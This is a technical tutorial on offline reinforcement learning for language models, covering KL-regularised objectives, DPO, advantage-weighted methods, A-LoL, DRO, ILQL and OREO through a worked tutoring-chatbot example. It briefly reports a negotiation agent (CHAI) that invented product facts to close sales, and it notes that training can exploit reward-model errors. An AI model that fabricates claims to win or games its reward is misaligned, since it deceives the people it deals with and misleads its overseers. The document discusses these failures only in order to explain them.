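# Offline reinforcement learning for language models with auxiliary reward terms

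## The basic terms: rewards, preferences and fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning improves a language model using a fixed collection of prompts, responses and judgements, without having the model write new responses during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that its behaviour earns a higher numerical score, called the reward. For chatbots, the reward usually represents human preference. People compare answers, and training makes the kind of answer they pick more likely. An auxiliary reward is an additional score the designer wants to raise, such as one for safety or reading level.

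The makers of a tutoring chatbot for ten-year-olds might have a large file of comparisons in which adults read two answers to the same question and marked the better one. Training on that file should make the chatbot more accurate and thorough, since adults tend to look for those qualities. But nobody asked the adults whether a child could follow the answers, so the labels don't record that. A readability formula can compute the reading level of any text from the length of its words and sentences, but using that number in training is harder. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) gives reading level as an example of something that preference training alone cannot control precisely without paying for a special round of labelling. It adds that a designer's goal can also be missing from preference data because users may not share it, or because it may not reduce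 to a choice between two answers.

### Policy, response and reference model

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, x, the action is the response, y, and the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses, π(y|x). The model produces its response in small pieces (tokens), each with its own probability, and the probability of the whole response is the product of these. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers in the field nonetheless treat the complete response as one action with one reward at the end. This removes much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult in robotics or games, where each action changes the situation for the next one.

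Training starts from an existing model, normally one that has learned to imitate good sample answers. A frozen copy serves as the reference model, π_ref, and training penalises the policy for moving away from it.

A small example is enough for most of the arithmetic. A child asks the tutor why the sky is blue, and only three responses are possible. Response A is correct and complete but full of words like "wavelength". Response B gives the same idea in plain words but leaves out some detail. Response C is poor. The reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). These numbers are arbitrary.

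### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the one that a person preferred. The preferred response is the chosen one and the other is the rejected one. There are no scores in such a pair. To get scores out of many pairs one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response an unknown score r and sets the probability that response 1 wins against response 2 at

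P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Let the preference reward in the example be r_p = (1, 0, −1). The model then predicts that A beats B in σ(1), or 73%, of comparisons, that B beats C equally often, and that A beats C in σ(2), or 88%.

In practice we have the labels but not the rewards, so we have to infer the rewards from the labels. The standard approach is to train a second network, the reward model, to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs. This formula depends only on differences between scores, so scores of (11, 10, 9) would predict exactly the same labels as (1, 0, −1). Preference data can therefore determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an additive constant.

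Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation. One of its limits is that it uses a single scale for all raters, so if a teacher prefers B and an engineer prefers A, it can represent the disagreement only as noise around one score. This limit is why *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) objects to ordinary preference training. It argues that a single reward model represents the average labeller, and many groups of users differ from the average.

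### Value and advantage

The value of a prompt, V(x), is the average reward of the responses a given policy would produce for it. The advantage of a response is its reward minus that value, r(x, y) − V(x). Under the reference model, the sky question has value 0.5·1 + 0.3·0 + 0.2·(−1) = 0.3, and the three advantages are 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. Response B is slightly worse than the reference model's average, even though its reward of zero looks neutral.

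The subtraction matters because prompts differ in difficulty. A readability score that is good for an explanation of tides might be poor for an explanation of where milk comes from. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents the value as one choice of baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before each update. The value is always defined for a particular policy and changes when the policy does.

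### The objective and its solution

Nearly all of this field works with one objective. For each prompt, find the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

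Without the penalty, the best policy in the example would give A every time. That would be harmless if r_p were exact, but a real reward model is an estimate from limited data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety where maximising reward alone would lead to single high-scoring answers. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), unpenalised training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well only because they exploit the reward model's errors.

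The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each response keeps its reference probability, times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) only makes the results sum to one. The shortest proof follows a route found both in Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, and in Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Write the reward as β · log exp(r/β) and merge it with the penalty:

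E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

= −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

= β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term of the last line does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the objective is maximized only at π = π*. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which proposes an offline method for models that handle images as well as text, derives the same formula using calculus. It adds a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to one, sets the derivative for each response to zero and solves the resulting equations.

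Dymetman traces the formula to statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and to control theory in the 2000s. Dymetman also says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

With β = 1, the three products in the example are 0.5·e ≈ 1.359, 0.3 and 0.2/e ≈ 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, Z ≈ 1.733, gives π* ≈ (0.78, 0.17, 0.04), where the objective equals log Z ≈ 0.55. The reference model scores 0.30, which is its average reward, because its penalty is zero. A policy that always answers A earns the highest possible reward but scores 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31 after the penalty, barely more than the reference model. Halving β moves the optimum to about (0.92, 0.07, 0.01), while doubling it keeps the optimum closer to the reference model, at about (0.66, 0.24, 0.10).

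Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change π*, because it multiplies Z and every product in the formula by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. It therefore doesn't matter that preference labels do not determine this constant, and the advantage can replace the reward.

The reference model also limits the effect of any reward. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward about 21β higher to become about as likely as one that the reference model gives almost every time.

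"Value" can refer to different quantities here. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the relation V* = β · log Z, which makes the optimal policy π_ref times the exponential of the advantage over β and removes the need to compute Z. In the example, this V* is 0.55, while the plain average reward is 0.30 under the reference model and 0.74 under the optimal policy. V* differs from both because it is the best attainable reward after subtracting the penalty. Comparing advantages across papers therefore requires checking which value each paper subtracts.

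With only three possible responses, Z is a sum of three numbers, but for a real model it is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute exactly. Rafailov and colleagues designed their method, DPO, so that Z cancels out.

### Adding the reading level

Now let the tutor's makers add their readability score. Badrinath and colleagues set the problem up as a sum of an unknown part and a known part. The preference reward r_p is unknown, and only the comparisons give evidence of it. The auxiliary reward R is a function that the designer can compute for any response, perhaps itself a weighted sum of several scores. With weight α on R the total reward is r_p + αR, and the solution needs no new derivation:

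π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r_p(x, y) + αR(x, y))/β).

In the example, R = (0, 1, 0), so only the plain response B earns the reading-level reward, and β is still 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected r_p | Expected R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, α = 0 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Optimum, α = 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
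| Optimum, α = 2 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The second row shows the tutoring problem on a small scale. Training on preferences alone reduces readability by cutting the probability of the plain answer, B, from 30% to 17%, because the adults preferred the complex answer, A. A weight of 1 brings B back to slightly above its starting probability, and a weight of 2 makes it more likely than A. The order changes at α = 1 + β·log(0.5/0.3), about 1.51. The auxiliary term must offset both A's one-point advantage in preference reward and its higher probability under the reference model, and the second offset grows with β.

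Moving towards B lowers the expected preference reward. At α = 2 it is still slightly above the reference model's. At α = 3 the optimum is about (0.18, 0.81, 0.01), with an expected r_p of 0.17, and the trained tutor is worse than the reference model by the raters' standard. The formula doesn't determine α, so the designer has to choose it.

Zhou and colleagues use weights that sum to one instead of a free α. The two conventions differ only in scale. For example, weights of one half each with β = 0.5 give the α = 1 row of the table.

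### Fixed data and fresh samples

Methods for reaching this target differ mainly in where the training responses come from. In on-policy training, the current policy writes responses, something scores them, and the policy is updated slightly before writing the next batch. In offline training, the dataset exists before training begins and never grows. Levine and colleagues place classic off-policy training between these, because the system reuses stored experience but each new version of the policy also adds to the store.

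Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Lambert notes that in work on preferences, "on-policy" often means only that the responses came from the same model before its preference training. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it is on-policy in this sense, because the reference model writes the pairs, but it is still offline, because training starts only after people have labeled the pairs and the file is finished. Training that is meant to be on-policy may also not be strictly on-policy. Zhang points out that when language models learn to act as agents, with episodes that last minutes, the trainer receives responses from a copy of the model that is already several updates old. Even without that delay, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same response.

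Fixed datasets are attractive largely because they save money and time. Generating text is slow, and on-policy training does it at every step. Badrinath and colleagues estimate that on-policy training of a model with 10 to 20 billion parameters or more takes weeks, for 10,000 to 20,000 steps at a modest batch size of 32. Zhou and colleagues report that their offline method produced a range of models with different trade-offs using a third of the computation that on-policy reinforcement learning needed. Lambert quotes figures from Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters. A full set of trial runs with DPO took about 18 hours, on 64 processors per run. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 processors. These times are not directly comparable, because the reinforcement learning had a different purpose and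 the team chose to prolong it. With fixed data, the tutor's makers can also reuse comparisons that they or others have already paid for, and they can run the readability formula over the whole file once, before training, and keep the scores.

Training makes the model give responses that differ from those in the fixed dataset, which contains no judgements of the new ones. Levine and colleagues call this problem distributional shift and count it among the central challenges of offline learning. They report that many methods that can reuse old data fail when they have no other data. A computable reward such as reading level does not remove the difficulty, because although the formula could score any new response, offline training never generates one. Much therefore depends on coverage, meaning how far the dataset already contains the answers a good tutor would give.

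## Ways to train a language model on scored responses that already exist

The methods in this section need a score for each stored response, and the tutor's makers have these scores from their readability formula. For now, we set aside the preference labels and use readability as the only reward, with weight α = 2 and β = 1, so r = 2R. The products in the formula for the best policy are then 0.5, 0.3·e² ≈ 2.217 and 0.2, and their sum Z is about 2.917. Dividing each product by Z gives the target (0.17, 0.76, 0.07).

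Nobody can set a real model's probabilities by hand like this, so training has to move the network towards the target in small steps, using the stored responses. Four families of methods do this with different losses, and their differences are clearest when the file lacks a good answer.

### Advantage-weighted likelihood

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every stored response. Advantage-weighted likelihood does the same but gives better-scored responses more weight. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived the weights in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* and tested the method on simulated bodies rather than text.

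Let π_θ be the network's policy, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The forward KL divergence, which puts the target first, measures how far π_θ is from π*:

KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ_y π*(y|x) · log π*(y|x) − Σ_y π*(y|x) · log π_θ(y|x).

The first sum does not contain θ, so training only has to reduce the second part. Substituting π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z turns that part into

−(1/Z(x)) · Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · log π_θ(y|x).

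This is an average over responses sampled from the reference model. If the file contains such responses, averaging over the file gives an estimate of it, and training needs no new text. The KL penalty in the original objective has the two distributions in the opposite order, so estimating it directly would require samples from the policy.

Peng and colleagues drop the factor 1/Z and put the advantage A where the reward was:

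L(θ) = −(average over the file) exp(A(x, y)/β) · log π_θ(y|x).

Both changes multiply all the weights for a prompt by the same positive number, so they leave the best distribution for that prompt unchanged. They do change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. If every stored answer to an easy prompt has R = 1, raw rewards give each answer a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, while advantages give each a weight of 1. Peng and colleagues found that this subtraction gave much better results than an older method that weighted by reward.

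Suppose the file holds 100 answers to the sky question in the reference model's proportions: 50 copies of A, 30 of B and 20 of C. The average of 2R is 0.6, so B has an advantage of 1.4, while A and C have −0.6. The weights are e^1.4 ≈ 4.06 for B and e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55 for A and C. Weighted imitation is therefore equivalent to ordinary imitation on a file with 27.4 copies of A, 121.7 of B and 11.0 of C. The probabilities that best fit those counts are (0.17, 0.76, 0.07), which match the target.

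Exponential weights can become very large, so Peng and colleagues cap them to keep gradients from getting too large. In the example, a cap of 3 would leave B at 0.70 instead of 0.76, which reduces the reward somewhat.

Because all the weights are positive, the loss never directly lowers a poor response's probability, and C loses probability only because B gains it. The loss also keeps the policy close to the sources of the file's responses, which may not include the reference model. If the file held 20 copies of A, 60 of B and 20 of C, the same weights would bring B's probability to 0.92. Correcting for this requires knowing how likely those sources were to write each response, which is unknown for a file of mixed origin.

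*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) keeps the weighted imitation but estimates the advantage differently. Peng and colleagues estimate it mostly from the rewards that followed an action in the recorded data. AWAC trains a second network, the critic, to predict total future reward. Training moves each prediction towards the next reward plus the critic's own prediction for the following step, which is called bootstrapping. On a simulated running robot, methods that relied on recorded returns learned about ten times more slowly than methods with such a critic. A single response with a single score has no later step to predict, so the two methods then differ only by a constant for each prompt. Unified Preference Optimization (Badrinath and colleagues) takes its loss for auxiliary rewards from this family of methods.

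### Importance-weighted policy gradients

Another approach climbs the expected reward directly. Its gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, which offline training doesn't have. Multiplying and dividing by π_ref turns it into an average over the reference model's responses:

∇E_{π_θ}[r] = E_{y∼π_ref}[ r(x, y) · (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ].

The ratio in the middle is the importance weight. A response gets twice the weight if the policy now gives it twice as often as the reference model did.

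In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a method called A-LoL on this formula. It treats the whole response as one action with one score, so the reward can be any classifier or formula that grades a finished text, or a sum of several. They first fine-tune the reference model on the stored responses so that they can treat those responses as roughly its own. Next they train a small value network on top of the frozen reference model to estimate advantages. This step requires sampling responses from the reference model to a set of validation prompts, but only once. A-LoL then discards every response with a negative advantage and trains on the rest, drawing the high-advantage ones more often.

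The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens and can become extreme, so Baheti and colleagues clip it to lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. They take the clip from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard on-policy algorithm. In PPO, the clipped ratio is part of the objective that training differentiates, so a well-scored response stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1 + ε. If someone ran PPO's loss on the fixed file with ε = 0.2 and the reference model in the denominator, B would stop rising near 0.3 · 1.2 = 0.36, well short of the target. In A-LoL, the clipped ratio only multiplies the gradient, so clipping limits the size of each update towards B but doesn't stop the updates.

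A-LoL therefore has a different optimum in the running example. It discards answers A and C because their advantages are negative, so every training step on this prompt raises the probability of B. The formula contains no KL penalty, and its maximum is a tutor that always answers B. How close the tutor gets to that depends on when training stops. One variant, A-LoL KL, replaces the ratio with an explicit KL penalty. Another sets the ratio to 1, which gives weighted imitation again, but with the advantage as the weight instead of its exponential.

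The main experiment used the Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people had marked the better of two chatbot replies. Baheti and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on 143,000 conversations with twelve methods, running each one three times. A classifier with 1.4 billion parameters supplied the rewards, and a larger one graded replies to 8,200 test conversations.

| Method | Average test score | Average length |
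|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| More imitation of preferred replies | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 | 44.0 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 |

DPO scored slightly higher, but its replies were much longer than the preferred replies in the test set, whose average length was 46.7. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those preferred replies. On helpfulness, it chose A-LoL's replies in 54% of cases and DPO's in 41%. Human judges chose them in 54% and 48% of cases. On safety, the human judges chose A-LoL's replies in 47% of cases and DPO's in 53%, although an A-LoL variant with a separate ratio for each token reached 63%. Each of these safety figures is based on fewer than 50 comparisons, so chance alone moves it by about seven percentage points. The results support little more than the claim that A-LoL matches DPO at this scale. The PPO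 model wrote very short, cautious replies, so the comparison doesn't show how well PPO can perform.

The loss needs no preference labels, but they still helped in this experiment, because all the reward-based methods trained only on replies that people had preferred, and the classifier was also trained on people's choices. A second experiment, with Reddit comments, did not rely only on preferred replies. Its reward was the sum of five scores between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and varied vocabulary. The per-token variant raised the total from 2.93 to 3.28 when trained on 88,000 upvoted replies, and from 2.87 to 3.18 when trained on 87,000 downvoted ones. About 48% of the downvoted replies had negative advantages and were discarded, which suggests that discarding such replies makes it possible to use poor data. However, the same five scores were used for both training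 and evaluation, so some of the gains may come from exploiting the scorers.

### Regression on the optimality condition

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, return to the penalised objective but turn its solution into an equation to satisfy. Dividing the formula for π* by π_ref and taking logarithms, with V* = β · log Z as before, gives

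r(x, y) − V*(x) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

In the running example, V* is log 2.917 ≈ 1.07. For B, the left side is 2 − 1.07 = 0.93 and the right side is log(0.76/0.3) = 0.93. For A and C, both sides are −1.07.

The equation has to hold for each response separately. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains a policy and a value network together to reduce the squared amount by which it fails:

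L(π, V) = ½ · (average over the file) ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β · log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )².

Richemond and colleagues write τ for β. The loss raises the probability of a response while the bracket is positive, lowers it while the bracket is negative, and doesn't change it when the bracket is zero. Low-scored responses are useful here because the loss lowers their probability by a definite amount and then stops.

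DPO needs pairs of responses because it never learns V. It subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt, and V cancels. DRO estimates V instead, so a single response with a score is enough. This is useful because chatbot users leave many single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and few comparisons. However, a prompt with only one stored response gives one equation for two unknowns, so the value network has to estimate V by generalising from similar prompts.

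A poor estimate of V makes the trained policy worse. In on-policy training, a baseline such as V reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Here the stored responses come from another distribution, so V can change the average gradient too. If V were stuck at 0 in the example, the loss would be lowest at about (0.31, 0.56, 0.13), with B 20 percentage points below the target. Consistent with this, sharing one network between policy and value in the experiments cut the win rate against the starting model from 77% to 56%.

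Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded responses, with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Another language model, PaLM 2, compared the answers. DRO's answers beat the starting model's 79% and 82% of the time. They beat those from KTO, an earlier method for single ratings that is based on the psychology of gains and losses, 63% and 58% of the time. DRO had the advantage of using the full scores, whereas KTO accepts only good or bad labels, so the experimenters split the scores at the batch average for it. They also tried three penalty strengths for KTO and used the best one, which favoured KTO. They did not compare DRO with DPO or A-LoL, and they describe their evidence as limited in tasks and scale.

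Three files for the sky question show how the losses treat data. The table gives the result if training minimises each loss completely.

| Copies of A, B, C in the file | Advantage-weighted likelihood | A-LoL | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | (0.17, 0.76, 0.07) | towards (0, 1, 0) | (0.17, 0.76, 0.07) |
| 20, 60, 20 | (0.04, 0.92, 0.04) | towards (0, 1, 0) | (0.17, 0.76, 0.07) |
| 50, 0, 20 | (0.71, 0, 0.29) | no training on this prompt | B anywhere from 0 to almost 1 |

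DRO reaches the same target from the first two files because its loss includes the reference model. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique when the file covers the same responses as the reference model. The file in the last row doesn't meet that condition because it omits B. The two remaining equations fix only the ratio of A to C, so any leftover probability can go to B without raising the loss. In practice, training starts at the reference model, where the loss is already zero if V is zero, so B stays at 0.30. With advantage-weighted likelihood, the probability of B, the plain answer, falls toward zero instead. None of the three methods can learn from this file that B is the readable answer, except by generalising from other prompts.

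### Learning values for turns and tokens

A seller who opens with a friendly question may get a better price ten turns later, but a single score for the whole conversation doesn't show which messages helped. Methods that account for such delayed effects learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after action a in situation s.

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applied this to haggling, turn by turn. The data came from crowd workers who played buyer and seller for 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The seller's reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, with a 20-point penalty if the negotiation ended in rejection. At each turn, a fine-tuned GPT-2 proposes five replies and a simple sampler proposes five prices. The Q-function scores the 25 combinations, and the system picks one at random, with higher-scoring combinations more likely to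 be chosen.

Q-functions trained on fixed data are known to overestimate some actions that the data doesn't contain. The usual training target is the reward plus the highest Q-value among all possible next actions. For text, those actions are all possible strings, most of which are not in the data, and a single overestimated string can make the target too high. CHAI takes the maximum only over replies that the language model proposes, which are plausible even if they are not in the data.

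Against five simulated buyers, CHAI's best version closed 89% of its deals and earned 67% of the list price on average, counting failed deals as zero. The same language model without the Q-function closed 33% and earned 21%. An older system with hand-designed dialogue moves earned a similar 66% but closed fewer deals than CHAI. Sixteen people who bargained with the systems rated CHAI as more coherent and more human than the plain language model. But CHAI also invented facts to help a sale. In one sample dialogue, it told a buyer that it had used the phone for "just a month", which the advertisement never mentioned. As Verma and colleagues note, nothing in the reward favours truthfulness, so an auxiliary reward would be needed to encourage it.

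In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) use expectile regression to avoid unseen actions altogether. Ordinary regression with squared errors penalizes predictions that are too high and too low equally, so it predicts the average. Expectile regression multiplies the squared error by τ when the observed value is above the prediction, and by 1 − τ when it is below.

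In the reference model's proportions, 30% of answers have a readability score of 1 and 70% have a score of 0. The best prediction m balances the weighted errors from the two groups: 0.3 · τ · (1 − m) = 0.7 · (1 − τ) · m. Setting τ = 0.5 gives the ordinary average, 0.30. Raising τ to 0.7 gives 0.50, τ = 0.9 gives 0.79, and τ = 0.99 gives 0.98. As τ approaches 1, the prediction approaches the best value in the data without passing it, so the method approximates a maximum using only stored actions.

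When outcomes are partly luck, a high expectile would credit a poor offer that happened to meet a generous buyer. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore use two functions. V(s) is a high expectile over the *actions* taken in situation s. Q(s, a) is a plain average over what followed action a in that situation. The training target for Q is the reward plus γ · V(s′), where s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 for later rewards.

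Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, brought this to text with one token as one action. Their method, ILQL, leaves the fine-tuned language model as it is and corrects its choices during generation:

π(a|h) ∝ π_data(a|h) · exp(k · (Q(h, a) − V(h))),

where h is the text so far, π_data is a model fine-tuned on the file, and k sets the strength of the correction, much as 1/β does elsewhere. Suppose the tutor has begun its answer and the next word is either "wavelengths", with probability 0.8 and Q = 0.1, or "colours", with probability 0.2 and Q = 0.9. At k = 1 the chance of "colours" rises to 0.36, and at k = 4 to 0.86. V cancels here, because it is the same for both words. The designer can change k without retraining, which is convenient for an auxiliary reward whose proper weight is uncertain. An extra term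 in training holds down the Q-values of tokens that the file does not contain, since π_data always leaves them a small probability.

The clearest experiment in the paper tests an auxiliary reward. An agent asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point for every turn on which a program still cannot identify the picture from the dialogue. The recorded human dialogues were already close to ideal for this task, and ILQL scored −5.21, no better than imitating only the best dialogues, which scored −5.07. Snell and colleagues then added a penalty of 2 points whenever the partner answered "yes" or "no". With the penalty, plain imitation scored −10.85, imitation of the best dialogues −7.48 and ILQL −5.57. A simpler method, which learned average values instead of near-maximal ones, came close to ILQL at −5.91. The ILQL agent trained with the penalty learned to avoid yes-or-no questions and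 still scored −5.41 on the original reward alone, about 0.2 points lower than without the penalty and not far outside the margin of error.

Such learning can be narrow, as a test on 4 million Reddit comments shows. ILQL got a perfect score when trained to avoid toxic comments. When trained to attract upvotes, it got a near-perfect score for upvotes but a toxicity score of exactly −5.00, the value for a moderately toxic comment. These were all small GPT-2 models. ILQL took twice as long to train as imitation and needed three networks during training and two during generation. In the picture task, Snell and colleagues also tried using advantage-weighted likelihood to turn ILQL's values into a policy. This method's best score was slightly lower, at −5.96, and its results varied about six times as much with the choice of settings.

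### When parts of a response need their own rewards

A single score is enough in principle for one reply to one prompt, such as a score for reading level. The model alone chooses every token, and picking tokens one at a time still lets it represent any distribution over complete replies. Turns matter when another person acts between them, because the best reply then depends on how that person may respond. A reward per turn also suits goals that concern every turn, as with the penalty for yes-or-no answers.

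Long reasoning is harder to train with a single score per response. The score describes the goal correctly, since the final answer is right or wrong, but it doesn't identify which steps were wrong. If a failed solution has nineteen sound steps and one wrong one, the method lowers the probability of all twenty. Designers are then tempted to add rewards for intermediate steps, which can change which policy is best. For example, if the tutor received a readability score for its text so far after each sentence, a three-sentence answer with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 would receive 2.1 in total, and longer answers would receive more.

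Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 which additions are harmless. Take any function Φ of the situation, called a potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. The best policies stay the same. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the reason is easy to see. Each Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), and that depends only on the prompt. The theorem also has a converse. For any addition that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

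In the tutor's case, let the true reward be the final readability, 0.7, and let Φ be the readability of the text so far, starting from zero. The three sentences then earn 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. The model gets feedback on each sentence, and the total is still 0.7. The best policy also stays the same under a KL penalty, because adding a constant to the reward for each prompt doesn't change the penalised optimum. Shaping of this kind can only speed up learning towards a goal already in the reward. A new goal such as readability has to be added to the reward itself, because it is meant to change the best policy.

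### Reasoning and agents since late 2024

Recent offline methods for reasoning combine these ideas. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) introduces OREO, which applies the condition behind DRO at every step of a solution. For a step a from situation s to s′ the condition is

β · log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right side is the reward for the step, shaped with V as the potential. Suppose a proof has a value of 0.8 before a step and 0.1 after it, and the step itself earns no reward. With β = 1, the logarithm should be −0.7, so the policy should take that step about half as often as the reference model does. The sound steps around it leave V unchanged, so they keep their reference-model probabilities. Summing the equation over all the steps gives DRO's condition for the whole response.

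OREO trains the policy and a value network together on solutions scored only on whether the final answer was right, and needs no preference pairs. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) reports that the value network can also guide a search among possible next steps when the model is in use, and that the method needs more computation for longer solutions. According to another survey, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), OREO outperformed earlier offline methods on the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH and on household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld.

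*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses importance weights and, unlike A-LoL, keeps bad responses. Keeping them is risky because a loss with a fixed negative weight on log π_θ can fall without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. The importance ratio reduces this risk because it shrinks along with that probability. Once the policy gives a wrong answer a hundredth as often as before, the loss's push against it is a hundredth as strong. The paper's method, TOPR, tapers these weights differently for good and bad responses. Le Roux and colleagues report that it trains stably without a KL penalty, including on fixed data, and that learning from both kinds of response improves accuracy and makes better use of the data. They also found the choice of baseline unexpectedly important, since it determines which responses count as bad. With scores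 of 0 and 2 in the tutor's file, a baseline of 0 produces no negative examples, while a baseline of 0.6 makes 70% of the file negative.

OREO was published three months before TOPR, so we can't tell from its comparisons which method is stronger. OREO is better suited to problems whose solutions divide into steps and usually fail because of one wrong step. TOPR is simpler because it needs no value network.

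*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* also describes A*-PO, a 2025 method that uses fixed data only in the first of its two steps. That step estimates the optimal value for each prompt offline. In the tutor's file, this would mean averaging exp(2R) over the stored answers and taking the logarithm, which gives 1.07 again. A*-PO then trains the policy by regression on fresh responses, one per prompt.

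## The reward implied by a preference-trained model, and how a known reward is added to it

The tutor's developers can score readability directly, but for the qualities adults look for, they only have labels marking which of two answers is better. DPO trains directly on these labels, using an identity that turns any policy into a reward. The same identity determines where a known reward such as readability must be added.

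### From a policy back to its reward

The solution of the penalised objective, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

DRO starts from the same equation, with β · log Z written as V*. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which we can compute for any response by comparing its probability under two models. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt.

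The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, so the second term cancels. Write y_w for the chosen response, y_l for the rejected one and r̂(y) = β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the implicit reward of the policy in training. The DPO loss is then

L_DPO = −(average over pairs) log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) ).

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the policy in the reward model's place. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term and acts only through the reference model.

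In the running example, the optimal policy for preferences alone is about (0.78, 0.17, 0.04), and its implicit rewards are (0.45, −0.55, −1.55). The true preference rewards are (1, 0, −1). Each implicit reward is lower than the true one by log Z, which is 0.55, so the differences between the responses' rewards are correct. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any rewards that fit the Bradley-Terry model can be written as the implicit rewards of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

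Any other term that depends only on the prompt also cancels, so the implicit reward can't be used as a score to compare answers to different prompts. B's implicit reward of −0.55 does not mean it is worse than an answer to another prompt with an implicit reward of zero, because the missing constants differ.

The gradient shows how the loss handles a single pair. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

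β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

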